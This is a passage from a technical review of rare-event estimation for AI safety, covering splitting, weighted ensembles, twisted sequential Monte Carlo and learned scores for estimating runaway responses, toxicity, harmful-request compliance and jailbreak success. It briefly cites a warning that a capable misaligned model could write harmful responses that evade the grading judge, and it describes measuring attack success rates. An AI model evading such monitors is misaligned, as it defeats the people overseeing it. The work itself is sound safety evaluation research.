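| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9.3 × 10⁻³ | 637; 1,267 | 2,800 | 0.018 |
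| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 0.013 | 3,706 | 1,900 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.016 | 1,336 | 1,900 | 0.023 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 1,425 | 1,900 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 7,070 | 1,900 | 0.050 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 1,839 | 1,900 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.16 | none | 200 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | none | 200 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | none | 200 | 1.0 |

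Most of these failures are not rare, so splitting saves little. With 1,900 responses from GPT-5.4, splitting with a perfect sampler would have an error of about 12%, compared with 20% for plain sampling. The gain is larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the errors with 3,700 responses would be about 17% and 90%. Splitting's real errors are probably larger, because nine steps leave a particle close to where it started.

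Length works well as a score partly because responses that fail to stop tend to run to the limit. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the last population started at 1,267 tokens, and 93% of its particles reached 20,000. Responses are cut off at 20,003 tokens, so many failures get the same score, but ties above the failure threshold are harmless.

The two scores conflict for some responses. One response from GPT-OSS-20B crossed the repetition threshold after only 636 tokens and ended with a polite request for clarification. It is a severe failure by its repetition score, although it used few resources. One from Qwen3.5-9B ran to the length limit but scored 0.9899 for repetition, just below the threshold.

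The choice of surrogate changes the distribution of prompts, and therefore the probability that the method estimates. When Nemotron-Nano-9B served as its own surrogate, its probability of reaching 20,000 tokens rose from 0.0093 to 0.55.

### Flat cells and sudden jumps

Rounding to the nearest token divides the 200-dimensional space into cells with flat sides, and all points in a cell give the same prompt. The ten open-weight models always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt produced the same response every time and the score is constant within each cell. Crossing into the next cell changes at least one token of the prompt, which can turn a response of 300 tokens into one of 20,000.

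This makes conditional sampling harder because no step size reliably changes the score by a small amount. A small step usually stays in the cell, so the sampler accepts it but the prompt and response don't change. A larger step changes several tokens at once, and the sampler rejects it if the new response scores below the level.

The acceptance rate can hide this problem. RareTrap adjusts its step size to accept about 30% of proposals, but an accepted move within a cell doesn't produce a new prompt. The number of distinct prompts among the particles would be a better measure of how well the sampler explores.

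Eshra and colleagues report that the responses become more severe from level to level. For GPT-OSS-20B, the median length rose from 323 tokens in the first population to 3,240 among newly accepted proposals in the second. These figures may include moves within a cell, so they do not show how many different prompts the sampler found. Stronger evidence comes from four settings in which the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in this comparison.

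Ties can also keep the level from rising. When Qwen3-14B was its own surrogate and z had 100 numbers instead of 200, the levels for length were 275, 275, 312, 569 and 626 tokens. For the second level to stay at 275, more than 900 of the 1,000 particles must have had responses of exactly 275 tokens. RareTrap's formula multiplies the estimate by 0.1 at every level, even when the level set has not changed, so each repeated level makes the estimate ten times too low. The paper gives no estimate for this run.

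Smaller ties cause smaller errors. If 150 of 1,000 particles score at or above the cutoff, the correct factor is 0.15, and using 0.1 makes the estimate a third too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and leave the correction to future work. They cite the method of Chan and colleagues, which counts the particles that qualify.

### Random grades and random responses

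GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sampled their tokens in these experiments, so the same prompt could produce a short response once and a very long one the next time. A judge that samples its grade can likewise give the same response different grades.

The solution is to treat the randomness as part of the input. A particle is then a prompt together with the random numbers behind its response and grade, so its score is fixed. The program generates one new response for each proposed prompt and stores the prompt, response and score together until the sampler replaces them. The method then estimates the probability of failure over random prompts and responses. Rescoring the survivors and discarding those that now fall below the level would break this rule, because it would give a particle new random numbers while still treating it as the same particle.

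Luck makes the sampler less efficient. If length depended entirely on chance and not on the prompt, a proposal would pass each level only as often as a fresh draw, which is 10% of the time at the first level, 1% at the second and 0.1% at the third. With nine steps per survivor, most particles at the second level would be unchanged copies.

When a judge's grades are random, one must also choose whether to define failure by a single grade or by the average of many. Suppose a judge gives a response 0.75 in 30% of gradings and 0.5 in the rest. If failure means a single grade of at least 0.75, the response counts as a failure 30% of the time. If failure means an average of at least 0.75 over many grades, it never counts, because its average is 0.575. Fixing the judge's random seed makes the grades repeatable, but similar responses can still get different grades for no good reason.

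### Judge errors

Splitting with a judge estimates how often responses get a high grade, which can differ greatly from how often they are harmful. Suppose 1 in 100,000 responses is harmful and the judge gives a high grade to 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows the effect of also giving high grades to a small share of harmless responses.

| Share of harmless responses with a high grade | Probability of a high grade | Share of high grades that are correct |
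|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |

A test with 1,000 harmless responses could not distinguish these three judges, since each would probably give no high grades. Plain sampling with the same judge would converge to the same wrong probabilities. But splitting is useful when failures are rare, and that is when mistaken high grades can outnumber correct ones.

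Selection can amplify the judge's errors within a single run. The algorithm copies responses that the judge grades highly, including harmless ones that the judge overrates. If those are easier to reach than harmful responses, they can come to dominate the population at an early level, and the run may lose the harmful ones, as in Breitung's examples with two failure regions.

A more careful judge, or a person, can check the final particles. Multiplying the estimate by the fraction that are truly harmful gives the probability of a response that is both harmful and graded highly. In the bottom row of the table, this would reduce 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The result is still 10% too low because it leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed. Stopping at a lower grade, such as 0.5, and checking the particles there would recover some of them, but not those that the judge grades at zero, because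 the algorithm discards them at the first level.

Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation but do not measure it. They warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that escape detection. Their check against 10,000 plain samples per request uses the same judge on both sides, so it tests the sampling method but not the judge. Some of their estimates are very small, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. If the judge gave a high grade to one harmless response in a billion, the true probability of a high grade would be about 200 times that estimate.

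The threshold also counts some borderline responses as harmful. The StrongREJECT instructions describe grades 2 to 4 as partial help, which may be vague, incomplete or incorrect, and a grade of 4 meets the threshold. One response that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes".

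## Half-written responses: predicting harm before it appears

A language model writes its response one token at a time, so a simulation can pause partway, drop some of the unfinished responses, copy others and let the model continue from the copies. Generating a response is therefore a path problem. The best score for an unfinished response is its hitting probability, the chance that the model will complete it into a failure. Nobody can compute this chance exactly, and a judge that grades finished text estimates it poorly.

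*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a relative of splitting to language models. Huber and Kim developed the method in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Splitting discards low-scoring particles, whereas weighted ensemble sampling sorts particles into bins and gives each one a weight for the probability it represents.

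### The algorithm

The aim is to estimate the probability p that the response to a fixed prompt scores at or above some threshold. The method keeps N unfinished responses and pauses at checkpoints, for example every few tokens.

1. Start N particles, each with an empty response and a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every particle to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the particles into bins and add up the weights in each bin.
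4. Choose how many particles each bin will have. Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number.
5. Refill each bin by drawing at random from its own particles, with chances proportional to their weights. The same particle can be drawn several times or not at all. Share the bin's total weight equally among its new particles.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the responses are complete. Score them, and add up the weights of those that fail.

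Suppose 100 particles each have a weight of 0.01, and 95 fall into bin A and five into bin B. After step 5, each bin has 50 particles. Each particle in A has a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019, and each in B has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001. If ten particles from B later fail and none from A do, the estimate is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

A weighted ensemble keeps at least one particle in every occupied bin, so a small group of promising responses cannot vanish just because another group currently scores higher. Because the bins need no order, the method only has to group particles, not rank them by how close they are to failure, as splitting does.

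### Why no grouping can bias the estimate

Let u(x) be the hitting probability of an unfinished response x, and let S be the sum of weight × u(x) over all particles. At the start, every particle is the empty response, whose hitting probability is p, so S = p. At the end, u(x) is 1 for responses that fail and 0 for the others, so S is the estimate. The estimate is therefore correct on average if no step changes S on average.

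Extending the particles with the next stretch of text does not change their hitting probability on average. An opening with a 1% chance of failure may turn into one with a 3% chance or one with almost none, but these outcomes average to 1%.

Refilling a bin doesn't change the average either. Suppose n new particles, each of weight W/n, replace the contents of a bin with total weight W. Each draw has an expected hitting probability equal to the bin's weighted average, so together the new particles contribute, on average, W times that value, which is what the bin contributed before. This holds for any n and any way of sorting particles into bins.

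The one condition is that the grouping and the particle numbers depend only on the text written so far. The rule can therefore change from one checkpoint to the next, and a program can create the bins during the run by clustering the particles.

### Two sources of variance

The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, Liu and colleagues show that the variance is σ²/N, where

σ² = U₀ + the sum over all checkpoints and bins of (π²/α)(V + U).

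For each bin, π is the probability that an ordinary response from the model would fall into it at that checkpoint, and α is the share of the particles that the algorithm assigns to it. The other two quantities are variances:

- V is the variance of the hitting probability among the responses in the bin. It has the same role as V in the two-queue network.
- U is the average variance that the next stretch of text adds to the hitting probability of a response in the bin. U₀ is the same quantity for the empty response.

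Perfect grouping makes V zero. U remains because a response's continuation depends on random sampling, but assigning more particles to the bins where that randomness matters most reduces U's effect. Plain sampling has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, so the efficiency of a weighted ensemble relative to plain sampling is p(1 − p)/σ².

An example with one checkpoint and two bins shows how much the grouping matters. Suppose 1% of openings have a hitting probability of 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the other 99% have 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the overall probability is about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each bin gets half the particles.

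| How the bins divide the openings | σ² | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous openings in one bin, the rest in the other | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| Two random halves | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 |
| 1% of openings set apart by a feature that has no bearing on the outcome | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, half the particles go to a bin that holds 1% of the probability and is no more dangerous than the rest. The other half cover the remaining 99%, so the method is half as efficient as plain sampling. With more bins, the loss can be larger.

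Random bins add almost no variance in this example because the checkpoint comes early, when all hitting probabilities are still small. Later, most responses are already certain to fail or certain not to. Redrawing particles at random then adds a variance of nearly p(1 − p), the total variance of plain sampling, and each further late checkpoint adds the same amount.

### Grading unfinished text

Liu and colleagues point out that running the judge on unfinished responses, the obvious way to sort them into bins, measures how much of the harmful behaviour is already present, and at the start there is usually none. If someone asks a model how to make a fake passport, the openings "I understand why you might" and "Here is what you will" contain no instructions, so a judge would grade both as harmless, even though they may lead to very different responses. As with coarse grades for finished responses,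 the judge's scores leave the early particles tied or separate them by irrelevant details.

The model's hidden states, its activations at each layer and token, may contain more information about what comes next. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which these activations predicted the safety of the finished response from its first few tokens. At the early checkpoints, they group nearby hidden-state vectors with k-means clustering, without training a predictor, and use each cluster as a bin. The clusters help if responses with similar hidden states also have similar hitting probabilities. At a chosen later checkpoint, when the text itself has become informative, the method switches to bins based on the judge's score.

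The variance formula assumes bins fixed in advance, but this method's clusters depend on the particles in the run, so the formula is only an approximation here. The proof that the estimate is correct on average still applies.

### Toxic stories

The first experiment used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The prompt began a story about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in her living room. A continuation counted as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. Of 1,048,576 ordinary continuations, 13 were failures, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

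Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of bins with two methods that learn to steer the model towards failures. One is the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. The other is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to predict how an unfinished response will turn out. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for language models. Liu and colleagues report 40 runs, each with a budget of 14,336 responses. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between runs.

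| Method | Average estimate | Spread | Runs that returned zero | Final responses that failed | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins from layer 4, averaged over all tokens, then judge | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Bins from layer 3 and the final layer, latest token, then judge | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Bins from layer 3, latest token, then judge | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
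| Bins from the judge throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues report efficiencies only for the weighted ensembles. Each efficiency is the variance of plain sampling with 14,336 responses divided by the square of the spread, and the same calculation gives the figures for the two learned methods. On this prompt, only the bins that began with hidden states matched or beat plain sampling.

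Bins based on the judge alone produced the highest share of failing responses but one of the worst estimates. Once a few toxic openings exist, the judge recognises them and the algorithm copies them, so a high share is easy to reach. The share doesn't measure how many different openings the failures came from, or whether the run missed other routes to failure.

The differences between the averages mean little. The best method's average over 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference value, which is based on 13 stories, has an error of about 28%. Agreement to within 1% or 4% is therefore luck, and so is some of the 50% by which the judge-only average exceeds the reference.

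The efficiencies are also uncertain. In every row, the spread is larger than the average, so most runs gave estimates that were too low and a few gave much higher ones. One more run with an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would have reduced the figure of 2.16 to about 0.7. The percentages of zero estimates for the weighted ensembles are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests those rows come from 34 runs rather than 40.

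### Choosing the layer and the switching point

The three versions with hidden states all switched to the judge at checkpoint 8, but their efficiencies ranged from 1.01 to 2.16. On a second prompt, about a rhinoceros, the reference was 4.39 × 10⁻⁵. The judge alone gave the closest estimate, 4.41 × 10⁻⁵, so its weakness on the cabinet story did not recur. Switching at checkpoint 8 with layer 4 gave an average of 4.23 × 10⁻⁵. Switching at checkpoint 12 gave 4.30 × 10⁻⁵ with layer 2 combined with the final layer, and 3.76 × 10⁻⁵ with layer 1.

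Liu and colleagues tested more layers and switching points than these and highlighted different ones for different prompts. Selecting the best settings after seeing the results makes a method look better than it would perform on a new prompt, where no reference value exists. They generally recommend using the final layer's hidden state, averaged over all the tokens written so far, which was comparatively reliable.

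A run can provide some evidence about its own bins, but only after it has found the failures. Dividing the total final weight of a particle's failed descendants by the particle's own weight at a checkpoint gives, on average, the particle's hitting probability. Liu and colleagues used these values to estimate how much each checkpoint contributes to σ². At most checkpoints, the contribution was much smaller with hidden states than with the judge alone. But the estimated contribution was zero for random bins, the worst method in the comparison, probably because most of those runs found no failures, so every estimated hitting probability was zero and there was no variation to measure.

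### Reusing a run for another definition of failure

At the end of a run, the weighted responses represent everything the model might write, including responses that don't fail, so they can also be used to estimate the probability of a different event without new sampling. For the rhinoceros story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which made the event about 6.6 times as common, and reused the responses from the original runs. The ensemble with layer 4 underestimated the new probability by 1%, and the judge-only ensemble overestimated it by 14%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated it by 61% and Angell and colleagues' method by 58%, because both concentrate on responses that met the original definition, and a sampler that did this perfectly would never produce the newly included responses.

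This is also a practical advantage over splitting, because safety definitions change and splitting discards most of the harmless responses along the way.

### Harmful requests to Llama

The second experiment used requests from StrongREJECT and its judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, each method had five runs of 1,024 responses, and the reference came from 10,000 ordinary responses. The weighted ensemble used the recommended final-layer average, then the judge. The table's figures are percentages, and its last column is the spread that plain sampling would have with 1,024 responses.

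| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues | Ensemble, judge only | Ensemble, hidden states then judge | Spread of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

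The ensemble with hidden states was closest to the reference in all three categories, using a setting carried over from the story experiment. This is better evidence for the method than the results on the cabinet story. The ensemble also took less time than the two learned methods, which have to be trained first.

In the first two categories, the ensemble was no more precise than plain sampling with 1,024 responses. Its final responses were harmful 2.9% and 2.3% of the time, about as often as ordinary ones or less often, so the algorithm had hardly shifted the population towards harm. There is little room to improve on plain sampling when failures have a probability of 3%. The ensemble's spread was less than half that of plain sampling only for illegal goods, the rarest category, where plain sampling would need about five times as many responses to match it.

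Hidden states are unavailable for models that companies offer only through an interface. For these models, Liu and colleagues suggest either using the judge throughout or clustering the unfinished responses with a separate model that turns text into vectors. They did not test the second option.

### Twist functions

Zhao and colleagues try to learn the hitting probability itself. Their method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which extends a population of particles step by step, weights them and redraws them in proportion to the weights. In the basic version, the weights for a rare failure depend only on the finished response, so the particles get no guidance before then. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) explains this problem for another kind of text generator. A twist function provides the missing guidance by assigning a positive number H(x) to every unfinished response x.

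If the model writes the text as usual, a particle's weight at each checkpoint is its new twist value divided by its previous one. The estimate is the product of the average weights at all checkpoints. The twist of the empty response is set to 1, and the twist of a finished response is 1 if it fails and 0 if not. Along a single response, the ratios cancel and leave only the final 1 or 0, so an inaccurate twist does not bias the estimate. A constant factor shared by all the twists at one checkpoint also cancels, so only their relative sizes matter. *Foresight* (2026) uses estimated twists for rare events in other random processes, and its probability estimate is also unbiased.

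Splitting uses only the order of the scores, so squaring them changes nothing. To work well, a twist must also have the right ratios between its values. If one opening is ten times as likely to fail as another, its twist should be ten times as large, but squaring the twists would make it a hundred times as large.

The twist can also change how the model generates responses. The full method multiplies the probability of each next token by the twist of the response up to and including that token, and the weights correct for the change. If H(x) were exactly the hitting probability, every response would end in failure. Each particle's first weight would be p and its later weights would all be 1, so a single particle would give p exactly.

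Contrastive twist learning, Zhao and colleagues' method, keeps the language model fixed and trains a small network to give higher values to the beginnings of failing responses. The difficulty is training this network, because every sampled response has zero weight in training until one crosses the threshold. At a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, only about one in 80 batches of 1,000 ordinary responses contains a failure. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes the same problem of sparse signals and addresses it by retraining the language model in several rounds, so that the desired outputs gradually become more likely.

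### Intermediate targets for training

Splitting reaches a rare event by passing through easier ones, and the same idea can help train a twist. In August 2026, Liu and three of the same co-authors published *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as a curriculum based on a classifier's score, in which contrastive twist learning trains on samples with progressively higher scores. Ordinary responses can reach the first target, so the network has examples from the beginning.

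These targets are still thresholds on the score of a finished response. If nearly all responses get the lowest grade, reaching even the first threshold above it is rare, so the curriculum has no easy first stage.

Xun and colleagues consider this the normal situation. A response either contains a slur or doesn't, and an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, so any graded signal needs careful design for each behaviour. They therefore excluded the multilevel method from their benchmark, which provides only yes-or-no labels. The benchmark measures how efficiently a method can build a sampler that produces a rare behaviour often and in realistic forms. Its 21 tasks use a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and behaviours such as profanity, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The reference samples come from a billion labelled responses.

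On the benchmark, neither contrastive twist learning nor the other training methods from earlier research did better than a simple alternative, which draws ordinary responses until enough show the behaviour and then fine-tunes the model on those. The earlier methods did worst mostly on the rarest tasks, where they found few examples. Zhao and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on exact samples works as well as their method or better, but judged it less efficient. Xun and colleagues attribute that judgement to a comparison in which the twist was trained with a graded signal.

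### The circularity of the ideal score

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a more general argument against relying on scores for unfinished text. The ideal score for an unfinished response is its hitting probability, which is the average of the hitting probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by each token's probability. Computing it this way means going through every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens. Also, as in the two-queue network, the ideal score at the start is p, the quantity being estimated.

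The alternative is to learn a score from sampled responses. The score would have to separate failures from harmless responses, and also give informative values to unfinished text and to finished responses that don't fail. Only about one in every 1/p sampled responses is a failure, so there are few failures to learn from.

The first half of the argument rules out an exact score, but an approximate one can still be useful. In the two-queue network, rough estimates of the ideal score still made splitting far more efficient. A weighted ensemble needs even less, only bins that separate openings likely to lead to failure from those that are not. A learned score also doesn't have to define failure, because in both weighted ensembles and twisted sequential Monte Carlo the actual judge decides at the end whether a response is a failure.

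The shortage of training data is the stronger objection, and the poor results of the training methods on Xun and colleagues' rarest tasks support it. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, contrastive twist learning needs examples of failure for binary events, and finding them can itself be a rare-event problem. Clustering hidden states needs no such examples, but its measured gain on the toxic stories was only about a factor of two.

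Instead of scoring unfinished text, the paper's proposed method changes the weights of a copy of the language model until failures become common, then corrects for the change with importance sampling. A yes-or-no rule defines the failure, and a separate differentiable signal guides the training. A penalty keeps the copy from differing too much from the original model.

For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used for training. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 responses per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

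These gains are not directly comparable with those of the weighted ensemble. Plain sampling is far less efficient at 10⁻⁸ than at 10⁻⁵, which leaves more room for improvement. Token events are also easier to train towards, because the model computes a probability for the token at every step, and this probability varies even in responses where the token never appears. A judge of finished text usually provides no such signal before the response is complete.

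## Scores learned from data or derived from a system description

If nobody can write a formula for closeness to failure, a program can build the score from past failures and simulations, or from a description of the system. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues use past failures in a version of subset simulation that scores an input by its position in a neural network's hidden representation.

### Rulers in a hidden representation

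A network called an encoder turns each input into a vector z. The method needs a set of inputs already labelled as failures or as normal, and an encoder that puts the two groups in different places. From the labelled vectors it computes a ruler, a formula that is meant to give higher scores to vectors nearer the failures. Let μ_b be the average of the failing vectors and μ_g the average of the normal ones. The rulers include:

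- the centroid direction, which measures how far z lies along the line from μ_g to μ_b
- the same line rotated by a fixed angle, such as 30 or 90 degrees
- the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from z to μ_b after dividing each direction by the failing vectors' spread along it (with a minus sign, so that nearer vectors score higher)
- the first principal component, which is the position of z along the direction in which the vectors vary most
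- the output of a simple trained classifier, such as logistic regression.

The rest of the algorithm is ordinary subset simulation, which keeps the top 10% of particles at each level.

A ruler ranks inputs but does not define failure, so its final threshold flags a somewhat different set of inputs. For language models, Wang and colleagues correct for this with two numbers from the labelled examples. Let T be the true failure event and A the event that the ruler's score reaches the final threshold. Precision is P(T | A), the share of flagged inputs that really fail, and recall is P(A | T), the share of failures that the ruler flags. Both P(A) × precision and P(T) × recall equal the probability that an input fails and is flagged, so

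P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall.

If splitting estimates P(A) as 10⁻⁵, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.25, the failure probability is 10⁻⁵ × 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. Their preferred threshold is the 75th percentile of the failing examples' scores, so three quarters of the known failures lie below it, and only the division by recall accounts for them.

### What the upper bound guarantees

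Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that the estimate is far too high. If the estimated fractions are not too high on average, the ratio of the running estimate to the true probability of the current level set does not tend to grow from level to level. By Ville's inequality, the ratio then has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, a run has at most a 5% chance of giving an estimate 20 or more times too high at one or more levels.

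This limit covers all levels at once, so it still holds if the user stops the run early. For a finished run, though, it is no stronger than Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for any non-negative estimate that is correct on average, including one from plain sampling.

The bound does not limit underestimates. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, but a safety case needs assurance that the probability is below some value. The inequality does not support Wang and colleagues' statement, made at one point, that the reported probability is a valid upper bound. Some runs on Breitung's test functions missed the main failure region and gave estimates about 100 times too low, which would easily satisfy the bound.

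The proof also assumes that the true fraction above each level is at least the 10% the algorithm uses. Because the level comes from a random sample, the true fraction is slightly lower about half the time, but this hardly matters with thousands of particles.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues estimated how often random perturbations make a classifier misclassify MNIST digits. They first compared 13 score functions on 50 images, then tested the best five on 100 others. They computed reference values from a million random perturbations of each image. The baseline was subset simulation with settings from SAFARI, a method for testing the robustness of explanations of a classifier's decisions.

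| Method | Average estimate | Mean absolute error | False positives in 100 images | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (reference) | 4.026 × 10⁻³ | – | – | 1,000,000 |
| Centroid direction rotated by 90° | 4.025 × 10⁻³ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 | 667,040 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.029 × 10⁻³ | 1.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 714,960 |
| Subset simulation, tuned settings | 9.636 × 10⁻³ | 5.72 × 10⁻³ | 70 | 447,160 |

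The learned scores' error is 400 to 500 times smaller than the baseline's, but Wang and colleagues do not state which score the baseline used. The tuning covered the number of sampler steps, not the score, and they attribute the baseline's error to a threshold that counts too many inputs as failures. The logit margin cannot have this fault, because it reaches zero exactly when the classifier changes its answer. The experiment therefore compares the learned scores with a badly placed threshold, and the logit margin might have been as accurate as they were.

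The failures were also not rare. At a probability of 4 × 10⁻³, plain sampling reaches a 10% error with about 25,000 queries, and the learned scores used more than 25 times as many.

The reported errors are also surprisingly small. If failures were spread evenly over the 100 images, sampling error in the reference would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per image, more than four times the error reported for the best score. Either a few images account for most of the failures, or the runs using the scores shared samples with the reference.

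### The jailbreak study

The second application estimates how often a language model gives an unsafe answer when a small share η of its users try to elicit one. A safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classifies the answers as safe or unsafe, and its hidden states provide the vectors for the score functions. The reference value is η times the success rate of the attacks in a collection of test conversations.

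With the best ruler, the first principal component, the estimates differed from the references by 2.6% on average for η between 0.1% and 10%. The references have 95% intervals that extend about 27.9% to either side, so an estimate within 2.6% of its reference can still be 20% or more away from the true value.

Some of the agreement may also be automatic. If the reference, precision and recall all come from the same labelled conversations, the correction formula returns the reference exactly whenever P(A) is right. The 2.6% would then measure only how well splitting estimated P(A), the probability of the ruler's event.

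The unsafe answers are also not rare among the attacks, which succeed 5% to 25% of the time. The overall probability is small because Wang and colleagues multiply by a small η that they chose. Plain sampling of 300 to 1,900 attack conversations would measure the success rate to within 10%.

### Choosing a ruler without a reference

The choice of score function made a large difference. The centroid direction rotated by 90°, the best score function on handwritten digits, was the worst on the language model. The Mahalanobis distance also did badly, because the vectors hardly varied in 56 of their 64 dimensions and dividing by these tiny spreads magnified random noise. Estimates made with this distance stayed at about 70% of the reference as the population grew from 20,000 to 500,000.

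| Ruler | Mean relative error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 2.6% | 2.91 |
| Centroid direction | 2.8% | 2.82 |
| Fisher's linear discriminant (a simple classifier) | 17% | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57% | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 115% | 1.13 |
| Centroid direction rotated by 90° | 4,000% | 0.04 |

The last column holds a criterion for choosing a ruler when no reference exists. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the scores of normal examples to those of failing ones,

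KL(p_good ‖ p_bad) = the average, over normal examples, of ln(p_good(score) / p_bad(score)).

The divergence is large when normal examples rarely get scores that are typical of failures. This matters because harmless conversations far outnumber attacks. Suppose that 10% of attack conversations score above the threshold, but only one harmless conversation in 10,000 does. With η = 0.001, there are 999 harmless conversations for every attack, so about half of the flagged conversations are harmless and the estimate is about twice the true value.

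Measures that treat the two groups symmetrically do not capture this. For example, logistic regression ranked first on the gap between the two groups' average scores relative to their spread, although its error was over 100%.

Across six rulers, the divergence has a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy, but resampling the rulers gives a 95% interval from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also compared 14 criteria, so the best one probably looks better than it would on new rulers. Even on these six, the divergence ranks logistic regression third, although it had the second-largest error. The divergence does clearly separate the two good rulers from the other four, and Wang and colleagues present it as preliminary.

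### Failures unlike the examples

Wang and colleagues also tested the best score function on a second style of attack. At η = 0.001, the estimate was 42% too low when they corrected it with the precision and recall measured on the first style, and 3% too high when they measured both again on labelled examples of the second style. The score function's ranking therefore carried over to the second style, but its precision and recall had to be measured again.

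The repair depended on knowing that the new style existed. Suppose the labelled failures are all of one kind, and the ruler never flags a second, equally common kind. Recall measured on the labelled failures is 0.25, but the true recall is 0.125, so the estimated failure probability is half the true value. If the missing kind makes up 90% of failures, the estimate is ten times too low. Extra particles do not help, because they only make the estimate of P(A) more precise.

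The need for examples also limits how rare the failures can be. A million perturbations of an image produce about 4,000 failures to learn from if the failure probability is 4 × 10⁻³, but almost certainly none if it is 10⁻⁹. Deliberate attacks can supply examples instead, but the failures they find may differ from those that occur by chance.

### Learning from weaker agents

Examples can also come from a less reliable version of the same system. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied agents that learn by trial and error, such as simulated drivers, and warned that plain sampling can miss their failures entirely. A poorly trained agent fails often, so a network can learn from it which starting situations are dangerous. The network's predictions then guide the tests of the fully trained agent. Like the lower levels in splitting, the weaker agent makes failures common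 enough to learn from.

DeepMind (2019) reported that the approach took minutes to find failures that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone undetected. These figures are for agents from 2018 and measure the time to find failures, not the accuracy of a probability estimate.

The predictor only selects the situations to test, and the simulation determines whether the agent fails. A wrong prediction wastes tests but does not change what counts as a failure. Let f(x) be the agent's chance of failing from situation x, and P(x) the normal probability of that situation. Importance sampling has the lowest variance when it draws x with probability proportional to P(x)√f(x), so a situation 10,000 times as likely to lead to failure as another should come up 100 times as often, relative to its normal frequency. Splitting would use only the ranking of the predictions, so f and √f are equivalent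 scores.

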